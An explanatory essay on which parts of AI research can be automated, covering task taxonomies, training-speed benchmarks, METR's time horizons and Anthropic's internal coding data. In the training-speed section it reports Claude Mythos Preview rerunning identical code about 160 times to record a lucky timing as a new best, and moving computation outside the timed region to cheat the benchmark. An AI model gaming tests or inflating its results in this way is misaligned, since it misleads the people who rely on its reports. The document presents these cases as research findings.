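# Which parts of AI research can be automated, and which resist it

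## The kinds of work in AI research and the properties of a task

AI research is the work of building, improving and testing artificial intelligence systems, and automating it means using AI systems to do parts of that work. Researchers commonly divide the field into capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more capable or less expensive, and alignment research, which is meant to make them act as intended and to check whether they do. The daily work is similar in both, since people write code, run experiments on computer clusters and argue about what the results mean.

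In 2023 the best AI systems could complete research tasks that take an expert a few seconds. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they now complete tasks that take hours or days, and staff at leading companies hand core research tasks to teams of AI agents, programs in which a language model runs code and uses other tools over many steps. Some staff hand over all their coding. The results are uneven, though. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's own figures in November. Its agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data), finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Understanding these differences requires some knowledge of what the work involves.

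### One project from idea to result

Suppose a researcher wants to make a language model cheaper to run by changing its attention, the part of the model that relates each word in a text to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other word, while sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. This is ordinary research work. One researcher interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), an interview study for the research group Epoch AI, had spent at least a month implementing and testing variants of sparse attention.

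The project starts with high-level planning, which means deciding whether it is worth trying to reduce the computing resources that attention uses and whether there is room for improvement. The next step is detailed planning, which means choosing which variants to try, what size of model to use, and what result would count as success. Senior researchers often set the direction and leave the experiment plan to junior researchers.

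The next stage is coding, which Owen divides into three jobs. Prototype engineering means getting a first version to work as simply as possible. Debugging means finding out why it doesn't work; one interviewee expected about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. Performance engineering makes working code faster, reduces its memory use or enables it to run at large scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes collecting or generating data in this stage.

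Running a small experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but for a large one people have to book computing power ("compute"), spread the job over many machines and watch for failures. One of Owen's interviewees painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Careful teams also run small tests first to catch problems before the main run. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes a "smoke run", which only shows that the parts of the pipeline connect, and then a "canary run", which uses real data under strict limits to check, for example, whether the model's error falls over a few passes through the data. People also monitor the main run. The team that trained OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta released in 2022, spent much of each day looking at error curves and system signals. They paused unstable runs, restarted from saved copies of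 the model and replaced unhealthy machines.

After the run, the researcher analyzes whether the sparse version kept its quality and, if it did not, whether the idea is bad or the code has a mistake. Last, the researcher tells other people about the results. For most of Owen's interviewees, this meant talking informally within the project, and they often treated the written paper as an afterthought.

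This order is approximate. When researchers find a bug or an odd result, they go through a smaller version of the same process within the larger project, guessing at the cause and running an experiment to test the guess. Sometimes the odd result matters more than the original question.

At least one AI system has carried out every stage of a research project, though this is a much weaker achievement than doing each stage well. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions. In a harder test, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to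 discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

### Engineering, research and the choice of goals

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work more simply into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. In the attention project, most of the hours go to engineering, but most of the decisions that could make the project fail are part of research.

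Anthropic also describes a ladder that its employees climb as they gain experience, and the ladder crosses the division. At the bottom, a person carries out a task someone else has specified, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." Higher up, the person receives a goal, such as "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load," and designs the approach. The most senior people choose the goal itself, such as by asking "What should the team build next quarter?"

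Anthropic reports that Claude has climbed part of the ladder in both engineering and research. In engineering, people still supply the goal but need not supply the method. In research, Claude matches or beats skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic is describing its own product from internal data, so these claims call for some caution. Still, the ladder makes a distinction that the split between engineering and research obscures, because it places deciding what software a team should build at the top and running an experiment someone else designed near the bottom. Work at the top requires research judgment, often called research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and next steps and at knowing which results to trust.

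### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Two fields and three rungs are too few to follow automation as it happens. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a much finer breakdown in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). They object that forecasters extend whichever trend is easiest to measure. Some extrapolate the growth of compute, and others extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Neither tracks the research job directly. They write that fine-tuning a small model is different from coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

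Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. It is far too coarse for AI research. The nearest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed under it is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI engineer does fits that description. O\*NET is this coarse because its designers set out to cover the whole American economy, and they did so before language models existed.

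The replacement has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each category has inputs and outputs. Work in Run, for example, might begin with a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and its supporting code, and end with a set of final results. Run is divided into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the service that users see stable, each with its own list of tasks. The scheme splits a task if AI might plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times. It divides tasks that call for taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree most about those. Sorting everything by phase of model development was considered but rejected, partly because a task like writing experiment code would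 then appear in several phases.

Each task carries a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | An occasional convenience, such as a lookup or polish for a write-up |
| 2 | A real speed-up on parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
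| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Denain, Kwon and Ho warn that the ratings are quite subjective. They drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming, and Epoch AI notes that posts in the series give their authors' views rather than the organisation's. They add that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply, and that some tasks may become unnecessary. A human team needs a memo that summarises its findings, for example, while a team of AI agents might not. A list based on human workflows would also miss any progress that future systems make by methods unlike present human research. For now, the list is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores, by showing which of the sixty-odd tasks each score bears on, than for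 measuring how far automation has progressed.

Counting tasks also gives a ten-minute decision the same weight as a month of coding, which Epoch's earlier interviews suggest could be misleading. In 2024 Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers from companies, open-source projects and universities for an hour each. Six of them stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, yet their descriptions suggest that these take little dedicated time. One pointed out that a badly chosen topic undermines the rest of the project. All eight said that engineering and debugging took up their days. An AI that took over the engineering would therefore free most of a researcher's hours, but the researcher would still have to make the decisions that determine whether the work is worthwhile.

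All eight expected automation over the next five years to come through engineering, but they differed about pace. Two thought that within five years agents would implement experiments from a plain-language description. Judging by how these two said they spent their time, that could cover half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% a very optimistic upper limit. The other four fell in between. The two optimists were closest, but even they allowed five years for something that took about two.

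Owen also sorted the kinds of work by how easily the interviewees thought AI could take them over. They expected prototype engineering, debugging and monitoring training runs to be easier, and high-level planning and analysing results to be harder. Their views were unclear or divided on detailed planning, performance engineering and organising large training jobs. The sorting has held up fairly well, and OpenAI's 79% on training-run checks is consistent with it. Debugging is a partial exception. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Three interviewees partly anticipated this, because they thought a bug with an explicit error message would be much easier for AI than unwanted behaviour with no message.

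Later interviews found that researchers expected a similar order of events. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI speeds up programming, then handles parts of research on its own, then runs whole research cycles. The interviewers had approached 182 people, some because they had published on self-improving AI, so the sample probably leans towards those who already took the idea seriously.

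### Four properties that come apart

AI will probably automate some kinds of debugging sooner than others. Four properties that apply to tasks at every stage of research explain such differences better than the names of the stages do. People often treat the four as one property and call the work "clear" or "well-defined".

A task is *decomposable* when someone can split it in advance into parts that different workers can do and check separately. For example, ten workers could each try out one published variant of sparse attention. But even when a task can be split up, there may be nobody who can judge the whole. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a giant team of average crowd workers who have to evaluate new work in string theory. A coordinator could hand out small questions, such as whether a cited result exists or whether one line of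 algebra follows from the last, and get many of them answered correctly, but the team would still struggle to judge whether the physics was any good.

A task is *predictable* when someone can plan its steps before seeing any results. One of Anthropic's standard tests lacks this property but has almost every other property that favours automation. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still gets through a fixed set of correctness tests. The model knows from the start what it has to achieve, and timing the program shows how well it did. But no one could list the changes in advance, because the model has to rewrite the code, run it, time it and use the result to decide what to try next.

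A task is *well-specified* when whoever sets it fixes the goal and the test of success before work starts. It is *checkable* when a person, or often a program, can test the result quickly, cheaply and reliably. These two properties are the easiest to confuse, but a task can have either one without the other. For example, changing a training algorithm to make a large model perform better is well-specified but hard to check. The goal and the measure are clear, but it takes a long time to learn whether the change really improved the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this delay among the bottlenecks that benchmarks fail to capture.

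Conversely, a task can be vaguely specified but easy to check, as in an incident at Anthropic. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. The company puts this among its most open-ended tasks, where nobody is sure beforehand what the answer will look like. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Such work normally takes two or three days. Once Claude had a candidate answer, anyone could check it by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

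These properties are all matters of degree. Checking can also be unreliable as well as slow. One of Owen's interviewees described code that throws no error but produces results he can see are mathematically wrong. Another asked what a researcher should conclude when an agent tries a new architecture and reports that it failed. The architecture may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake, and finding out which may take as much effort as doing the work by hand. Alignment research has a further problem, because an AI system might try to hide its misbehaviour, as Chan and colleagues point out. A good score on a safety test would then be weaker evidence than the same score on a test of speed.

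### Three levels of feedback

Carlsmith sorts research into three levels according to how people can tell whether it is good, so his scheme describes checkability in more detail. He calls the picture highly simplified.

"Number-go-up" is his name for work with a clear, quantitative measure. The standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Capabilities research has many such measures, which is one reason people expect AI research to be automated early. Alignment research has some too. For example, researchers can try to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tests or flatters its users.

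"Normal science" is the ordinary work of experimental fields. Its questions are vaguer, such as whether an experiment was well run, how to read the result, what else it predicts, and what to try next. Humans have a good record of answering these questions, which Carlsmith credits to constant contact with data that can prove an idea wrong and to formal methods, as in mathematics, which he also counts as normal science. Fields with little of either struggle. Economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain. AI researchers have an unusually strong position because they can inspect both the behaviour and the internals of their models and repeat experiments at computer speed. Much alignment research is normal science, including experiments in which a model trained on insecure code becomes misaligned in other ways.

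Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that can be evaluated only by thinking and arguing, typically philosophy and futurism. In alignment, this includes working out how an AI system might become dangerous, defining notions such as agency precisely, and writing the overall argument that a system is safe. People persistently disagree about such things, which makes human judgment unreliable for grading an AI's work on them. This worry motivates his argument about the order in which to automate alignment research. The label doesn't depend on how hard the thinking is. Carlsmith counts Einstein's relativity as normal science, even though it was a giant conceptual advance, because experiment and mathematics could test it. Work can also change level. As models have improved, some early speculation about deceptive AI has become testable by experiment.

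The levels do not rank tasks by how difficult they are for AI. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy, and he notes that conceptual work need not wait for experiments. The levels do not measure time or cost either. Testing an improvement to a large model's training may yield a single number but take weeks of expensive computing, whereas an experiment on a finished model's behaviour can be cheap and quick even though its result needs interpreting.

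The attention project includes work at every level. The speed of the new code can be measured as a number. Finding out why the model got worse at long documents, if it did, is normal science. Judging whether the team should have spent its quarter on attention is harder to classify. Carlsmith puts research taste and the ranking of experiments under normal science, but his own test is how much evidence is available when someone has to judge the work, and there is little when a team chooses a direction. Small pilot experiments reduce the uncertainty, but the results that would settle the question come only after the team has committed its people and compute.

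## Making training code run faster

Many training programs work correctly but waste most of their hardware's capacity. Speeding up such a program without making the trained model worse is one of the AI research tasks where AI systems have most clearly overtaken people. The researcher sets the goal and the test before work starts, and a computer can run the test in minutes.

### How an agent finds a speed-up

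A training program repeats one step thousands of times. In each step it takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. The length of the whole run is therefore

total time = number of steps × time per step.

An agent can speed up training by shortening each step or by reducing the number of steps. It shortens a step by changing how the hardware carries out the calculation, and it can measure the result almost at once. Reducing the number of steps requires changing how the model learns, and the agent usually has to train the model to the end to find out whether it still reaches the same quality.

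The agent usually starts by profiling, which means running the program briefly with a tool that records how long each operation takes. Because the steps are so alike, a few seconds of profiling show where the time in a full run will go. Often the graphics processor (GPU), which does nearly all the arithmetic, sits idle while the ordinary processor prepares the next batch of data. The agent can also use the profile to calculate the largest speedup a fix could give. If the GPU waits for data during 30% of each step, removing the wait makes the step at most 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, times as fast.

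Next, the agent rewrites the slow part. It might prepare data in the background, do some of the arithmetic with fewer digits, or merge several GPU operations so that the chip reads and writes memory less often. When it runs the new code, it finds many mistakes quickly because they crash the program within seconds and produce an explicit error message. The correctness checks are meant to catch mistakes that let the program run but make it calculate the wrong thing. A check might compare the new program's output with the old one's, or require the trained model to reach the same error on text it has not seen. A complete training run takes only minutes if the model is small enough.

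Finally, the agent times the program and gets one number, which nobody has to interpret. It keeps the change if the number improved, undoes it otherwise, and profiles again, because removing one bottleneck exposes another. Nobody can plan this work in advance, but that matters little. At ten minutes a cycle, an agent can try 48 changes in eight hours, so it can make progress even if most of them fail.

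The weakness of timing is that the same program takes slightly different times on different runs. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an account of agents competing to train a small image classifier quickly, bases each score on 200 runs of the same solution. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, to optimise some code. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement. The code's typical time had settled at about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a chance result of 7.473 as a new best.

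### Anthropic's repeated test

Anthropic's standard training-speed test has each new model speed up the same small training program, so the results can be compared over time. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, gives two results from between those dates: 16.5 times for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 34 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

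Speed-ups compound, so a 52-fold gain is slightly less than three fourfold gains in a row, which would make 64. A speed-up also doesn't convert neatly into hours of human work, because people slow down once they have found the easy gains. In another task from the same collection, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. Anthropic treats a 4-fold speed-up on this task as equivalent to one hour of expert work, a 200-fold speed-up as eight hours, and a 300-fold speed-up as forty, so the last 32 hours make the kernel only one and a half times as fast. Mythos Preview's best result was 399-fold.

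Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers comparisons between models, and between models and people, more informative because they all start from the same program. The models improved very quickly by this measure, but each gain was proportionally smaller than the one before. Opus 4.5's result was 5.5 times Opus 4's, Opus 4.6 roughly doubled it, and Mythos Preview added about half again. There may be less waste left in the program to remove. The later models were also released closer together, which left less time for improvement between them.

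Some of the difference between models may come from the scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and use other tools. On the kernel task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. The experimental scaffold was enough to put the older model ahead of Mythos Preview's published result.

A high score can also come from cheating. In the training-speed test, Mythos Preview found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant calculation into it. The timer then measured only how long it took to look up a finished answer. Anthropic had not seen this trick in these tests before. It excluded the invalid runs, and people checked the top-scoring runs by hand. Checking results is about as easy here as anywhere in AI research, but someone still had to read the code to confirm that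 the program was actually faster.

Mythos Preview cleared Anthropic's eight-hour thresholds on every task in the collection, and the forty-hour threshold on two of the three tasks that have one. Anthropic concluded that the collection could no longer provide evidence that a model lacked the skills needed to speed up AI research. By September 2026 it had turned to other measures. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section for the old tasks and instead covers the CoBench benchmark and some broader measures of acceleration.

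In the same document, Anthropic judged that its newest model was still "well below" its human researchers and engineers. That judgment fits with the test results because of how tasks are chosen for tests. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's shortcomings are hard to show to outsiders because the model does very well on tasks that are defined and verifiable enough to serve as formal evaluations. The features that make training speed convenient to test also make it easy for AI to improve, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model can do the rest of a researcher's job.

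### What a better model saves a researcher

Anthropic's test measures agents working alone, but a researcher usually works with the model. The useful measure is then researcher uplift, which is how many times more a researcher produces with AI than without it. Researchers' own estimates of uplift are unreliable. Anthropic has polled its staff, but it also cites evidence from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

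A randomised trial avoids relying on such estimates. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud tried out one design. They gave every participant eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an already trained model further training. They randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6.

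People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The design removes two common sources of error. Models are assigned at random because the keenest or most skilled users might otherwise choose the newest. The task is fixed because people might otherwise bring the AI the jobs it is good at, making the average benefit look larger than it would across all their work. However, the result applies only to that task. Bravansky and Mahamud chose one with a clear numerical goal, where a stronger model has the best chance to help. The ratio could be much smaller for a researcher who is deciding what to study.

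The figure of 1.8 also comes from comparing two groups that both had AI, so it measures the benefit of switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Fable 5's full uplift over working without AI would be 1.8 times that of Opus 4.6, which this comparison doesn't measure. Because the trial counted people's active time, the savings in calendar days or computing costs could be different. METR published the trial as a pilot, in a series of unpolished notes that get less review than its main research, so for now its method is more useful than its estimate.

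### Hours, days and the limits of a time budget

Any comparison between people and agents on this kind of work depends on how long the people have to work. On Anthropic's kernel task, for example, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, while Anthropic expects a 4-fold speed-up from one hour of expert work and a 200-fold speed-up from eight.

In 2024, METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), an early set of tasks for such comparisons. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* describes seven tasks of three types: making programs run faster, lowering a model's error, and raising a model's win rate. They include optimising GPU kernels, repairing a corrupted model and fine-tuning a language model to answer questions. The tasks are open-ended, so participants can keep improving their scores until time runs out.

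Agents can now make use of several days of working time. The best public evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. According to 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises an April 2026 post from METR's *Notes*, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. As of April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents.

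Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, tested 18 models on a variant of the contest for its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, in 153 runs without human help. The variant measures training steps instead of time, so an agent has to make the model learn more efficiently and gains nothing from making the hardware work faster. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which was still awaiting acceptance, needed 2,600, according to Prime Intellect's account of the rules.

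Fable 5 came closest, getting down to 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap. It saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours, which closed 41% of the gap, and another 284 over the following 7.7 days. Returns declined steeply, but the agent was still making progress long after the eight hours that METR gave its human participants.

The extra time also inflates Fable 5's lead. After one day, it was only 35 steps ahead of the next model, Claude Opus 5. Its final lead was 194 steps, but it had worked for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for only 2.9, and Opus 5 might have narrowed that lead with another week. Older models did much worse, though they also had less time. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap in about a day. No model matched the human record. The human contestants built on many people's earlier discoveries, but the agents may have drawn on some of them too, since the contest is public and its tricks could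 have been in their training data.

The models also differ in what they change. In the image-classifier contest, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the fastest existing solution, so they went back to an older one by Keller Jordan. Most of their gains came from shortening its training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, which is useful tuning but requires no new idea. Fable improved the fastest solution by changing the network's pooling (how it condenses an image) and reorganising how the GPU carried out the work.

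In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based the judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest that METR (2026) had also used to test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit both evaluations before METR approved them.

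### From a small model to a frontier training run

Anthropic's 52-fold figure does not mean that AI can make the training of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, 52 times as fast. Anthropic says explicitly that the figure is not a real-world training speed-up. The main reason is that expensive training code contains much less waste. If a company's program already uses 40% of its chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity, even a perfect rewrite that left the calculation unchanged could make it only 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. The same kind of rewrite could produce a 52-fold gain only if the original program used less than 2% of that capacity.

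Even a 10% speed-up would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run. But small tests don't include some of the work needed to find such gains. A frontier run spreads the model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly and sometimes fail. A change that helps on one machine can be useless if the chips spend their time waiting for each other.

Changes to how a model learns carry a different risk. They may help a small model but do nothing for a large one, or even harm it. In *The Smol Training Playbook*, the AI company Hugging Face describes training its own language model. Promising results from small experiments sometimes failed to carry over to the larger scale, and the team had to restart a training run after one trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). Researchers cannot repeat a run of that length 48 times in a day to see what works.

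Still, some small-scale discoveries do carry over to larger models. The third record in the NanoGPT contest, which uses a 124-million-parameter model, introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step). The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large language models, later used Muon to train them. It took far larger training runs than the contest's to establish that Muon was useful at the frontier.

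Agents that are good at making training code run faster could cheaply supply many candidate improvements for large runs, and people would have to decide which ones are worth an expensive test. Agents help more directly with small runs. Researchers try most ideas on small models first, so if an agent doubles the speed of those experiments, the same chips can run twice as many. How much that speeds up AI progress overall depends on what else is holding it back.

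## Writing and maintaining a laboratory's software

A small training program is tidier than most software. A laboratory also depends on data pipelines, tools for running its clusters, monitoring systems and the products it sells, and many engineers change this code every day. Automated tests can show whether a change works in the cases they cover, but not whether it solves the right problem or whether another engineer will understand it a year later. AI agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, but estimates of the length of task they can handle differ more than tenfold, depending on whether researchers use benchmark tasks or a company's real work.

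### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI's ability at software work is METR's time horizon. METR calculates it from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, that is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run of the task.

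Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and checks suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If β is 1, for example, it is a quarter of h, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

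The result measures how difficult a task the agent can do, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who knows which tasks are in the first group can therefore rely on the agent for those tasks much more than the average suggests.

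METR doesn't classify a task as long if its length comes only from repetition. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR's long tasks are well-specified and checkable, but they are hard to split up and nobody can fully plan them in advance.

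### Longer tasks and faster growth

In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks in its original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even an enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

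On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published results on new and much longer tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It therefore grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with roughly threefold under the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. Results were weaker on costlier tasks. METR also added more open-ended work, and the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

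The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from only a few attempts, and leaves out failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to account for both problems. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, putting the latest figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

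The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The doubling time itself could be wrong if stronger people happened to attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

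It is also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI than the shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Much of the leap from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. Today's models are far beyond it, so this unevenness does not explain their recent gains.

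### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so people and agents need no prior knowledge of the project. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. METR therefore advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. An engineer who already knows the code might need much less time, so a 27-hour horizon corresponds to fewer than 27 hours of that engineer's work.

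The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, where people have to deal with colleagues and pursue goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

Data from AI companies suggest that these omissions matter a great deal. The figures that Udinmwen reported come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), including the finding that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The difference between 46% and 90% is large, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's agents may use different models and the company may define success differently from METR.

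The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger version of this comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which sets benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon against data on real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

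The benchmark side of this comparison is uncertain because Naam did not use METR's direct measurements, but converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of a model's ability, into time horizons. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. He used little or no data from Anthropic, whose models might do better. Even so, the conversion would have to be wrong by a very large factor to explain the whole gap.

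An 80% horizon of 12 minutes and success on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks could both be right if success on real work falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent may fail a ten-minute job because nobody told it about a local convention, but finish a three-hour job for which it has all the information. If so, better instructions and access to a project's history might help agents more than the ability to work for longer.

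The newest models still show a gap between benchmark scores and performance on the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### Anthropic's data on its own code

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research.

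The amount of code is weak evidence of its quality, so Anthropic also measures how often coding sessions succeed. It classes tasks as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended. Diagnosing the crashing training jobs, which Claude traced to a debugging flag, was an open-ended task. Another Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. The success rate on open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

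Such a large rise probably reflects real improvement, but the 76% figure is less reliable. A user who overlooks a bug makes no correction, so the judge could count a session that produced bad code as a success. The judge may also share some of the agent's blind spots, since both are Claude models. Engineers choose which problems to bring to Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can cause short-term swings in the rates.

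Claude also does maintenance that people would have kept putting off. In April 2026 it delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. The engineer who oversaw Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would not have been done otherwise, so the gain was a more reliable product rather than four years of saved salary.

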